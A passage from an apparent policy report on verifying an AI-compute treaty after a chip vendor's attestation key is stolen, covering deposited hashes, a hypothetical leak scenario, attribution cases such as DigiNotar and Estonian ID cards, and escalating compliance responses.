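It is less clear what happens after someone steals a processor's provisioning certification key (PCK). Elod asked on Intel's user forum, in *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform*, whether Intel had a recovery procedure and whether an inspection followed by physical sealing would be enough. A treaty body would need the same answers. The question had no reply by November 2025, though this doesn't prove Intel lacks a procedure.

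### What a deposited hash can prove

Even after a successful repair, the parties would have to decide what to do about the attestations they had already accepted. Any attestation made since the compromise began would be in doubt, and the parties may not know when it began.

Estonia could defend its old documents because legally binding digital signatures there always carry a time stamp. According to Cybernetica, this meant Estonia could show that people had signed before the flaw became public. That was reasonable evidence for contracts between citizens, but it is weaker between rival states, because a spy agency might have known about the flaw for years before the researchers published it.

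A treaty could time-stamp records by requiring the prover to deposit a hash of each day's records with the verifier that same day. Any later change to the records would then be detectable. But suppose that on day 50 the prover runs a forbidden model, forges a report that its servers are running the approved software, and deposits a hash of that report. If investigators compare the report with the hash a year later, the two will match. The match proves that the prover made the report on day 50, but not that the report was true.

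The deposit still has some value if the report was false, because it prevents the prover from inventing a new explanation after learning what the investigators have found. If the electricity meter reading for day 50 doesn't fit the work in the report, the prover can't replace the report with one that does.

### A key that leaked 200 days before discovery

In this hypothetical scenario, a treaty has been in force for a year, and each of the declared data centre's 1,250 servers has sent one attestation a day. On day 365, the parties learn that somebody has copied the key the CPU vendor uses to certify its chips. Investigators establish that the thief copied it on day 165, when the vendor was moving it to new equipment. The servers sent 206,250 attestations before the leak and 250,000 in the 200 days after it.

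| Position | Records from before the leak | Records from the 200 days after it |
|---|---|---|
| Rely on the vendors' keys | Survive if the verifier can prove when it received them | None survive, except reports signed with chip keys that inspectors had already recorded |
| Spread trust over several roots | Survive on the same condition | Claims that an unaffected root also supported |
| Verify without mutually trusted chips | Hashes from the taps survive | Hashes from the taps survive, but the verifier can check them only if the prover kept the data |

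Under all three positions, the reports' dates need evidence that doesn't depend on the stolen key, because the thief could forge reports dated before the leak. The verifier's own copies or the deposited hashes would provide that evidence.

The vendor's certificate alone can't authenticate any of the 250,000 attestations made from day 165 on, even if all of them are true. Inspectors could still trust some of them if they had a register of the chips' public keys. The thief can certify new keys but can't sign with a real chip's key, so an attestation is still reliable if it was signed with a key that inspectors recorded before day 165. On AMD's chips, this works only until the next firmware update, which gives the chip a new key. If the prover updated all its servers on day 225, inspectors could trust the attestations from the first 60 days but not the other 175,000, unless they had recorded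 the new keys in person.

If a treaty spread trust over several roots, the records that survived a compromise would depend on what the second root had attested. Reports from the site's NVIDIA GPUs would still be genuine, but they don't identify the model. If the verifier had recomputed 300 randomly chosen answers a day for 200 days on another vendor's server, outside the prover's control, and all had matched, those 60,000 checks would survive. For each day, they would show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the answers in the log were false. If a device had one processor from each bloc, every record would survive a leak of only one bloc's key.

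**Verifying without mutually trusted chips.** The taps' hashes don't depend on the vendor's key, so all 200 days of hashes remain valid. The verifier can also take new samples from the doubtful period, but only if the data behind the hashes still exist. Baker and colleagues suggest that, to protect users' privacy, the prover might store sensitive data for only a few days when nothing looks wrong. Even if the prover stored them for 30 days, the verifier could no longer check 170 of the 200 days.

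Storage is cheap. At the prices Baker and colleagues use, storing data for a month costs about 0.02% as much as processing them with a large model, so storing them for a year would cost about 0.2%. The main obstacle is that a year of private conversations would tempt thieves. The data could be encrypted and kept under the prover's control, but the parties would still have to choose between privacy and the ability to check old records.

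If investigators could not establish the date of the leak, the parties to a treaty that relied on the vendors' keys would lose confidence in the whole year's attestations, except any that a register could confirm. The repeated answers and the taps' hashes would be unaffected because they did not depend on the stolen key. If the thief had instead copied the secrets of the chips themselves, the register of public keys could not have confirmed any of the attestations.

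### Telling a fault from cheating

Finding that a key was stolen doesn't show that the prover stole it or used it. The thief might be a third state, a criminal, or someone who wanted to frame the prover. Who caused the compromise is therefore a separate question from whether anyone used it to hide a violation, and the treaty can often work without an answer to the first.

That first question took a lot of work to answer at DigiNotar. Hoogstraaten and colleagues copied about 400 disks from 265 systems and published their final report almost a year after they began. One of the intruder's programs contained a signature that had also turned up after an attack on Comodo, another certificate company. The intruder usually connected through other computers, but on one occasion connected directly for a few seconds from an address in Iran. This and other traces suggested where the intruder was, but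 not whom the intruder worked for, if anyone. The investigators had DigiNotar's cooperation, and the Dutch state had put its own director in charge of the company. A treaty's investigators could not expect as much access to a vendor in a rival country.

Intent can be unclear even when everyone agrees on what happened. Estonia later learned that its card manufacturer had generated the secret keys of more than 70,000 cards outside the chips, which the rules forbade. Whoever generated a key could have used it without the card. Postimees' *New ID-card fault could have been intentional* reports that the machines had been programmed this way to avoid long queues, and that the manufacturer denied wrongdoing. A plan to keep copies of the keys would have left the same physical evidence. ID.ee's *The PBGB will replace nearly 12,500 ID-cards*, an official notice about the affected cards still in use,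 quotes an official who knew of no misuse and declared all past signatures valid. A government can settle the matter that way for its own citizens but not for a rival state.

The verifier can use statistics to rule out some innocent explanations at the declared data centre. If random faults cause about 1.25 false alarms a day, as in the earlier example, the chance of 12 or more in one day is about one in 100 million. But that calculation assumes the faults are independent, and a single expired certificate could make every server fail at once. The verifier would have to rule out such shared causes before accusing anyone.

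Baker and colleagues offer a series of increasingly severe responses to findings like these:

- The verifier asks for clarification.
- It investigates the suspicious site or activity more closely, for instance with more samples and interviews.
- It uses more intrusive methods than the treaty normally allows, and may eventually read the prover's code.
- It demands a pause in computing.
- The parties impose part of a penalty, or impose the full penalty with some probability.

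The last option is meant to stop a state from committing many small violations that are each too ambiguous to punish. It would be hard to apply after a vendor compromise, because an honest prover could be punished for somebody else's theft. A better basis for penalties would be the prover's conduct during the investigation. Baker and colleagues note that a treaty can make refusal to cooperate itself a violation. The verifier could then act against a prover that locked out inspectors or withheld the data behind a hash, without first proving who stole a key.

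Some studies of arms control recommend a permanent commission of experts to handle such questions. The United States and the Soviet Union set one up in 1972. When American officials used it to object to the Soviet use of an air-defence radar during missile tests, the Soviets soon stopped, although the two sides had not agreed that it was a violation. A commission on AI could similarly agree on new keys, extra inspections and a rerun of the doubtful work without deciding who was guilty.

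New START's Bilateral Consultative Commission, which handled questions about compliance, was supposed to meet at least twice a year unless the parties agreed otherwise. Russia called off a session planned for November 2022, and the two sides never rescheduled it. A commission can therefore resolve disputes only while both sides want it to, and two meetings a year would be far too slow for a data centre that could complete a forbidden training run in three days. The treaty would have to make urgent steps automatic, such as suspending the key and increasing the replays.
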